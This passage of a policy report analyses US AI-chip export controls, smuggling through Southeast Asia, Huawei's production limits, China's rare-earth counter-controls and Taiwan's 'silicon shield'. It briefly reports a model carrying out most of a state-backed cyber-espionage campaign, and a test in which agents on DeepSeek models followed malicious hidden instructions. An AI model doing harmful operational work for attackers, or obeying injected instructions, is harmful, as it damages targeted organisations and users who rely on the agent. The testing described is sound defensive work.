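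Small shipments are much harder to catch. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips over two years works out to about 80 eight-chip servers a day across all routes into China. A day's servers would fit in a few shipping containers, and Singapore's port alone handles the equivalent of more than 40 million containers a year. Smugglers also relabel the goods, in some cases as tea or toys. The United States has trouble catching smuggled chips too. CNAS estimates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

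Host governments also lack evidence they can get only from other countries. Singapore can establish what a buyer promised Supermicro, but to show the promise was false, it must find out where the servers went from Malaysia. In the largest alleged case, the accused worked for an American company, which no host government supervises.

Malaysia introduced its permit almost two years after BIS extended the headquarters test to Chinese-owned buyers abroad, and did so under pressure from Washington. Money probably explains some of the delay. Data centres brought Malaysia a large share of its new investment, and a government has little reason to question tenants who pay on time and break no local law. But banks are now holding back loans over the smuggling investigations, so weak enforcement can also reduce investment in Malaysia.

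Singapore has a credible reason for refusing to enforce foreign export controls. If a trading hub enforced American controls as such, it would find it awkward to refuse a request from Beijing to enforce Chinese ones. Singapore can punish much of the same conduct as fraud under its own law, but its prosecutors then have to prove that someone lied, and some of the records they need are in the United States.

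## Do the controls slow China, and can China supply others?

The argument for the US chip controls makes four claims:

1. Advanced compute gives a country military and economic advantages.
2. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use.
3. China cannot soon replace what it loses.
4. The delay is worth more to the United States than the lost sales and the extra push towards Chinese self-reliance.

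China's ability to replace American chips matters to other buyers too, because a country that could supply itself would soon have chips to sell.

### What compute is worth to an army and an economy

Cyber-espionage provides the best recent evidence of military value. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. Training such a model takes a very large cluster, but chip controls would not have stopped the attackers, because they used Claude over the internet and needed no chips of their own.

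Much other military work needs far less compute. An army could simulate weapons or sort satellite images with a few thousand accelerators, and the Chinese government can take those from civilian companies if it has to. Chip controls can hold back China's best models and limit how many people use them, but they can't keep AI out of the Chinese armed forces.

The economic claim is easier to support, because a company that sells AI services needs more chips as it gains customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If a country is short of chips, its AI companies have to ration their services or charge more for them.

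### How much compute China has

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Their share had fallen over time. The drop is large, since Chinese customers brought in 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls.

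*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) still quotes a higher Epoch AI estimate of roughly 15%. That number probably comes from an older dataset, which covered only 10–20% of the computing power in the world's clusters, according to *US vs China*, a website that collects statistics on the AI race.

The 5% leaves out smuggled and rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, and estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million of them. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives these rough totals:

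| What the total includes | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own openly | 1.0 million | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.7 million | 8% |
| The same, plus the low estimate for rented chips | 2.3 million | 12% |
| The same, but with the high estimate for rented chips | 10.7 million | 53% |

The last row is an upper limit and almost certainly far too high, since it would mean that Chinese companies use more than half of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless it makes providers identify their customers. The controls have clearly cut the compute that Chinese companies own, but they may have cut the compute those companies use by much less, at least until BIS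 began to license large rentals in November 2026.

### Huawei's memory problem

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend accelerators, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The Ascend chips are also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million:

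880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has almost twice that.

Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else at present. Epoch AI divides the 2026 output as follows:

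| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, of a slower type than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM.

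CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast. Epoch AI cites a forecast that it will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia is also putting more computing power behind each gigabyte of memory, so the overall gap closes slowly. The table compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM:

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Combined lead |
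|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

Lithography is the other constraint. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to estimates quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

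Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the tools for bonding dies fall outside US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip only for 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028 using a much denser process.

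Huawei has been speeding up its chip designs. It plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than it had previously planned (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). At the event where it announced the date, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

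In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of all the H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. The controls look effective at keeping the United States far ahead until at least 2030, but they may delay China by only a few years in reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability.

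### Few chips, strong models

Sceptics of the controls can point to how close Chinese models are to American ones. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, quoted in *US vs China*, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all models with published weights on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American models are only some months ahead of it.

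Chinese developers have come this close with a small share of the world's chips. They have published efficient training methods, and they may also train on the output of American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. Chip controls do little to prevent this.

Beijing's behaviour also supports the sceptics. The roughly 600,000 licensed H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong in November would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's total output this year. Beijing would be unlikely to turn away so much compute if it thought compute was its main problem.

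Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese developers themselves say limited compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to using less training compute than its leading rivals. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

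The leading Chinese developers also prefer to train on Nvidia's chips and still largely do so. They use Chinese chips more for running finished models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, The Straits Times reports.

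The shortage is therefore real, even though it has left China's best models only months behind. Benchmarks compare a handful of published models, so they leave out the stronger models that American companies hold back. They also don't measure how many customers a developer can serve. China could lose a lot of business because of a chip shortage while its benchmark rankings barely change.

### What the delay costs

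Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, though it later sold some H200s there under licence. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $95 billion) by 2030.

Lost Chinese sales cost Nvidia less now than these figures suggest, because TSMC's packaging lines are full and Nvidia can sell the same chips to customers elsewhere who are waiting for them. The loss will grow if supply ever catches up with demand.

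The push towards self-reliance may be a more serious drawback of the controls. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips report faults to the company, which can then improve its software and its next designs. Nvidia built much of its lead through this kind of feedback from American developers. Epoch AI thinks the same could happen at Huawei, but that the process is at an early stage.

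Selling more chips to China might not have prevented this, because Beijing's doubts about foreign chips go back to the ZTE case in 2018. Now that Beijing also restricts imports, the United States can no longer keep Chinese buyers dependent just by offering to sell to them. Part of the shortage in China is also now Beijing's choice, so the United States can't attribute all of it to its own controls.

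The case for controlling memory and chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for controlling finished chips. China wants these goods and cannot make good enough substitutes, and the lack of them explains most of Huawei's weakness. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity for Ascend dies by the end of that year, so restricting memory is the most effective control for now.

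Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens before 2030, Huawei will still be producing a small fraction of Nvidia's output. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may reach that point with its own chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States will have given up a large market for little benefit. Estimates of chip production do not show when AI will become decisive, so the fourth claim has the weakest support.

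### Malaysia and the Ascend chips

Huawei is also leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Malaysia is the best test so far of whether a third country can buy it.

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips in breach of US licence requirements, because their design or manufacture relied on American technology. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item if they know that such a breach has occurred.

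The case is strongest for the 910C. Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* in The Decoder. BIS wrote its warning to cover other advanced Chinese chips too. It did not name the newer 950, but that chip's TPP of 8,000 puts it well inside category 3A090.a.

China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company that cancelled a Huawei order because of the BIS warning could therefore face legal trouble in China.

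Six days after the warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to use Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. The government distanced itself from the statement a day later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). Her office retracted it without explanation. The ministry said the project was not the government's and that Malaysia was committed to all applicable export control laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). By then David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had used the speech to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Fortune (2025).

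The episode involved very little hardware. Teo had said that the project's first AI cloud ran on eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, while Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. American pressure may well have caused the retreat, but the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would have treated an actual purchase.

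Malaysia returned to the idea in 2026, and by September it was considering the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones or publicly refused to follow the BIS warning. In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask that American companies take part. By 9 December Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026).

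The US government reacted similarly in Egypt. When Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips there, the State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). No penalty has become public in either country.

The company that runs the data centre faces more legal risk than the government that orders it. If a Malaysian operator used Ascend chips, BIS could punish it by refusing its next licence for Nvidia chips.

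#### How many chips, and how good?

A project of this size is within Huawei's means. Suppose Malaysia spent half of the $494 million on accelerators at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT:

247,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 12,350 chips

That is less than 1% of Huawei's output for 2026, but Malaysia would have to compete with Chinese buyers. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips equal half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The 910C may be easier to get at first, but Huawei makes it with foreign memory that is running out, so Malaysia might not be able to add more later.

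Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power, so 12,350 of them would match roughly 10,000 H100s on paper. That would be plenty for a national service used by ministries and hospitals, but not for Malaysia's commercial data centres, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors.

Buyers would get less in practice because most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it. Huawei plans to train 30,000 Malaysians and develop 200 local partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). The training would help Malaysia use the chips but also make it harder to change supplier later.

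Ascend chips are better suited to running finished models (inference) than to training new ones. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power, and the Ascend 950DT's bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second is slightly higher than an H100's. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. If Huawei's 60% price rise applies on top of the assumed $20,000, the 950DT would cost $32,000 and offer less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

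### Free models still need chips

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. A country that uses one does not need the huge cluster required to train its own.

Running a large model for a few users takes little hardware. DeepSeek's best-known open model has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and one with eight Ascend 910Cs has 1,024, so either can hold the model with room left to process requests. A cloud with eight Ascend chips could therefore have been a working demonstration, though far too small to serve a whole country.

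Small buyers gain the most from these models. A university can use older or weaker accelerators, including some below the US control thresholds, and a government can spread its chips over several sites. Adapting a model to a local language also takes much less compute than training one from scratch. But serving more users still takes more chips, so free models don't remove a country's dependence on whoever supplies or rents out those chips.

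Chinese models don't require Chinese chips. Kimi or DeepSeek can run on Nvidia hardware in Kuala Lumpur or on rented accelerators in Tokyo, and nobody can remotely withdraw a downloaded copy. China's draft export controls on AI would exempt technology that is already public, but a developer could still decide not to publish its next model. A country that cannot train its own would then fall behind.

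Users also have to consider security. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested software agents built on DeepSeek models. Agents using the most secure of these models were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The tested models are now old, and the US government has an interest in the result, but a ministry can run similar tests on a downloaded model before trusting it with public records.

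## China's controls on minerals and technology

China makes too few accelerators to gain much by withholding them, but it refines most of the world's supply of several metals that foreign chipmakers need. It can therefore retaliate by counter-control, which means responding to another state's export restriction by restricting something that state buys. Unlike a retaliatory tariff, which raises the price of goods, a counter-control can cut off their supply.

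Rare earths suit this purpose well. They are 17 metals, most of them fairly common in the ground, but separating them is difficult and polluting. China had 91% of the world's refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). A new refinery takes years to build, and for many uses no other metal works as well, so rare earths nearly pass the three-condition test for a chokepoint.

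### Gallium and germanium

China announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, three days after the Netherlands announced new controls on chipmaking machines. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. Its exports of both metals fell to zero in August, when the requirement took effect, and partly recovered as officials approved applications.

A shortage of gallium or germanium would affect data centres through their power converters and lasers, which use gallium, and their optical fibre, which uses germanium. TSMC could still make accelerators during a gallium shortage, because the logic die is mostly silicon. The European price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 per kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025.

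On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China stopped almost all exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In the same notice, it banned sales of any dual-use goods to the American military. It also threatened to punish anyone, in any country, who passed restricted Chinese goods on to American buyers, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*. This provision copied the American rules on re-exports, but China did not yet claim authority over goods made abroad.

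Traders seem to have found ways around the ban. In the five months from December 2024, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Much of it was probably Chinese, so Beijing also has a problem with diversion through third countries.

### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

Since 4 April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to send seven rare earths to any country: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers many alloys, compounds and magnets that contain them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents the rule as retaliation for US chip controls. The more immediate cause was probably the tariffs President Trump announced two days before the rule took effect.

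The rule does not apply beyond China's border, and it exempts finished electronic components made with the magnets. A foreign manufacturer can therefore avoid the licence by buying the whole component from a Chinese factory, which benefits China's industry as well as its diplomacy.

China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week. Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, cut planned output of its first electric car by about two-thirds for April to September, although India had no part in the dispute. By that autumn yttrium oxide cost more than ten times as much in Europe as in China, because too little was licensed for export even though the world had enough.

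### From a missing licence to a late chip

Chipmakers need yttrium for plasma etching, which uses a corrosive, electrically charged gas to carve circuit patterns into a wafer. The gas would also corrode the machine, so manufacturers spray the parts inside the etching chamber with yttrium oxide, which resists it.

Each chamber needs very little. A coating 0.15 millimetres thick over one square metre, at a density of about 5,000 kilograms per cubic metre, contains:

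1 × 0.00015 × 5,000 = 0.75 kg

A factory that recoated 1,000 such chambers once a year would put 750 kilograms of yttrium oxide on their parts each year. It might have to buy a few tonnes, because much of the spray misses the parts.

Coating companies do not publish their stocks. Suppose that one of them holds 13 weeks' supply, and that the chip factory it serves has enough spare parts for another 13 weeks:

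1. A Chinese refiner applies for a licence. Chinese rules give officials 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide. If they approve the shipment on time, the coating company probably never runs out.
2. If no licence comes, the coating company runs out in week 13. Makers of new etching machines can no longer get coated parts, so plans to expand chip factories slip.
3. The chip factory fits its last spare parts in week 26 and starts taking worn chambers out of service.
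4. The foundry makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, so buyers receive fewer chips from about week 42.

On these assumptions, a buyer of accelerators would notice nothing for most of a year. The shortage would last for months after licensing resumed.

Japan may be partway through this sequence. In October 2026 Japanese officials and traders warned that a yttrium shortage could disrupt chip, car and defence production within months, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Chip factories should be easier to protect than carmakers or jet-engine makers, because chip factories need only a few tonnes, which a government could reserve for them.

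### Foreign goods with a trace of Chinese metal

On 9 October 2025 China claimed authority over goods made in other countries. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued by the Chinese commerce ministry, would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence before sending listed goods from one foreign country to another, if any of these applied:

- The goods came from China.
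- Certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value.
- The foreign factory had used Chinese technology for refining rare earths, making magnets or recycling.

The 0.1% test covered magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal vaporised to coat wafers. A Japanese company selling a $20,000 motor assembly to a factory in Taiwan would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnets held $20 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the older American rule on foreign goods with US components, a $20,000 product would usually have needed permission only if its controlled US content exceeded $5,000.

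The technology test copied the US foreign direct product rule. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* finds that the notice as a whole closely follows the American regulations. China also extended its bans to companies at least half owned by listed ones, ten days after BIS had done the same. The ministry called such controls common international practice in an interview published in SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025), and American practice, at least, supports that claim.

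The United States could enforce such a rule more easily because foundries depend on American machines. China could cut off a company's rare earths, but it would first have to learn that a magnet had gone from Osaka to Taiwan. The notice therefore told each seller to give the next buyer a written declaration of the product's Chinese content.

Officials would have decided case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, which include every leading accelerator. The same would have applied to memory chips with 256 or more layers and to the equipment for making either type of chip. Applicants would have had to explain who was buying what, giving Beijing a view of the chip supply chain much like the one Washington gets from licensing.

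China suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, before the clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect. The notice therefore had no measurable effect on chip output, but in the month before the suspension, companies discovered that they knew little about their magnets.

### Pressure on Japan in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military and to anyone else whose use of the goods would strengthen that military. The ban also applies to sellers in third countries who pass on Chinese goods, but it does not name specific materials, according to the German law firm GvW (2026).

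China then began restricting exports to named companies. By late June it had barred 40 Japanese organisations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, from receiving dual-use goods. It put others on a watch list, including TDK, a large maker of electronic components. To supply TDK, a Chinese exporter must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not help Japan's military, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026).

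Chinese trade data show much wider effects than the January text would suggest. The figures below come from Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* and News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*:

| Material | Main use | Chinese exports to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets | None since January, in data published by July |
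| Tungsten carbide | Cutting tools for car parts | None for six months to July |
| Rare-earth magnets | Motors | 111 tonnes in July, 52% less than a year earlier |
| Germanium and graphite | Optics and batteries, among others | No significant change |

China's total magnet exports fell by only 3.6% over the same year, so a general shortage can't explain the drop. Officials have apparently held back licences for car parts under a policy that mentions only military use.

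Japanese customs figures are slightly different. They show that Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and none from China in four of the six months, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarises a Nikkei report. A little may have come from China in March and April. The two countries may also classify the material differently.

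Yttrium imports fell by 74% to 204 tonnes, which implies about 785 tonnes in the first half of 2025:

204 ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 785

Japanese companies have drawn on stockpiles and scrap. Mitsubishi Materials, a large tungsten processor, now gets about 70% of its material from recycling, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Japan began investing in recycling and other suppliers after China cut off rare earth supplies in 2010, but it was still vulnerable to Chinese export cuts in 2026.

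### The draft list of 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, software agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt public technology and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

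The draft is closer to the model-weight controls in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule than to the foreign direct product rule, because it focuses on technology leaving China. Unlike BIS's November rule, it does not restrict remote use.

The list is still a draft, so no output figures show its effect yet. Until the final list takes effect, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. If Malaysia builds separate American and Chinese AI systems, it could need Washington's approval for the chips in one and Beijing's approval for a model in the other.

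### A truce until January

Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed ones. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy American soybeans. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027. He said China was buying the promised soybeans but too little of other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

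The truce covers only some of China's controls. The position in early December 2026 was:

| Chinese measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Near-total ban on sending them to the United States, 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military, 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
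| Rules on foreign-made goods and further rare earths, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on Japan, January 2026 | In force |
| Controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Draft, with advance registration |

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS announced its rule on remote access. They were friendly in public but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. They did not settle what would happen after 10 January, or whether either side would relax the controls that the truce leaves in place. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

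### Does mutual dependence restrain them?

The argument for restraint is that each side can do the other enough harm to deter escalation. Events give this argument some support. The truce came only three weeks after China's October 2025 rules, even though Trump had threatened an extra 100% tariff in between. China also threatened countermeasures over BIS's remote-access rule, but a week later it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

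Despite this restraint, neither government has given up its main controls. The United States still blocks sales of its best accelerators to China, and China still requires licenses to export the seven rare earths. Each is trying to depend less on the other, China by making its own chips and the United States by paying for mines and refineries outside China. If they succeed, each country's controls will do less harm to the other.

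Third countries get little protection from this balance. China put pressure on Japan throughout the truce, with restrictions that The Straits Times describes as apparently calculated to cause pain without provoking the United States. Japanese officials had to ask Washington for help in persuading Beijing to ease them. BIS's November rule likewise burdened Malaysian and Singaporean data-centre companies, though its main target was China. A bargain between Washington and Beijing can shift pressure onto a smaller state, because restricting that state's trade harms the two powers less than a direct confrontation would.

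Samsung could need licences from both the United States and China. It makes flash memory in Xi'an, China, where new equipment already needs annual American approval, and a refusal would leave the plant with ageing machines. If China revived Notice No. 61, Samsung might also need Chinese approval for equipment going to its factories in South Korea, because its newest flash memory has more than 256 layers. This would apply to machines containing enough Chinese rare earths, and a refusal would delay new production lines there.

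Samsung could obey both sets of rules, but one government's approval would not override the other's refusal. Chinese officials might also ask for information about processes and customers that South Korean law or Samsung's contracts require it to keep secret. South Korea hosted the meeting that produced the truce, but it is not a party to the truce and has no formal say in whether the rules return in January.

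## Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

Mutual dependence hasn't stopped the United States and China from restricting each other's supplies, but it might still prevent a war. The "silicon shield" is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attack on Taiwan, which China regards as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. Nearly every leading accelerator passes through a factory in Taiwan, so a war there would reduce the world's supply far more than any export licensing rule has.

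### Craig Addison's argument

The technology journalist Craig Addison introduced the idea in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), which pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. He expanded the argument into a book the following year. Taipei Times (2009) summarized the book as arguing that an attack that interrupted this production would be self-destructive for China. Andy Grove of Intel called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

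Addison was writing about computers and their parts in general. Today's version concerns TSMC, which takes almost three-quarters of the world's foundry revenue. It has four premises:

- An attack would stop Taiwan's chip production.
- The loss would badly damage China.
- The loss would also bring the United States into the war.
- Chinese leaders know all this and give it great weight.

For Taiwan's chip industry to deter an attack, the loss of its production would have to damage China or prompt an American response, though it might not need to do both. The deterrence argument fails if production would continue during an attack, or if Chinese leaders would accept the cost.

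### Could China capture working factories?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" (Taipei Times, 2022). In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) explain that this is because TSMC needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, which an occupying army could not seize in Taiwan. They argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be a reason to invade.

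This part of the argument is convincing. China could capture the factories, but it would struggle to make leading chips in them. ASML could withhold spare parts and, as Bloomberg reported in 2024, disable its machines in Taiwan remotely.

The deterrence argument is weaker if Taiwan gives in before any fighting. A government that accepted Beijing's terms under pressure might hand over intact factories with their staff still at work. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would then have to choose between supplying a company under Chinese influence and shutting down their own main source of advanced chips.

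### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

In an invasion, China would land troops to take the island. In a blockade, its warships and aircraft would stop traffic in and out, which international law treats as an act of war. In a customs quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would claim the right to inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some of them back, and Beijing would call this law enforcement.

| Operation | What would stop chip production | How soon |
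|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Damage, power cuts, absent staff, the loss of foreign support | Hours or days |
| Blockade | Shortages of gas for power stations, then of chemicals and industrial gases | Weeks |
| Customs quarantine | Shortages, if enough ships turn back or stay away | Months, or never |

Natural gas is Taiwan's weakest point in a blockade. It generates about half of the island's electricity, and nearly all of it arrives by tanker. Taiwanese law requires importers to hold 11 days' supply, rising to 14 days in 2027. If consumption stays the same, the stock lasts for:

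days of stock ÷ share of deliveries stopped

Taiwan's gas stock would last 11 days in a full blockade. If a quarantine stopped a quarter of the tankers, the stock would last 44 days, and Taiwan could extend that by burning more coal. Taiwan could buy gas elsewhere when the Strait of Hormuz closed, but in a full blockade it could not receive any.

TSMC would not necessarily stop on the twelfth day of a blockade, when the gas had run out. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran war games of a blockade in 2025 and estimated that Taiwan had about seven weeks of coal and twenty weeks of oil. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. Without gas, the government could keep the company running by giving it about a fifth of the remaining power, leaving less for households and other factories. TSMC's local suppliers would also need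 power, and its helium could not be stored for long.

Finished chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine at sea might not interrupt exports. This is a serious weakness in the silicon shield, because Beijing could put heavy pressure on Taiwan, pausing whenever the island's gas stocks ran low, without causing the chip shortage that is supposed to deter it.

### What a war would cost

The main estimates of the economic damage differ by a factor of five:

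| Estimate | Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity |
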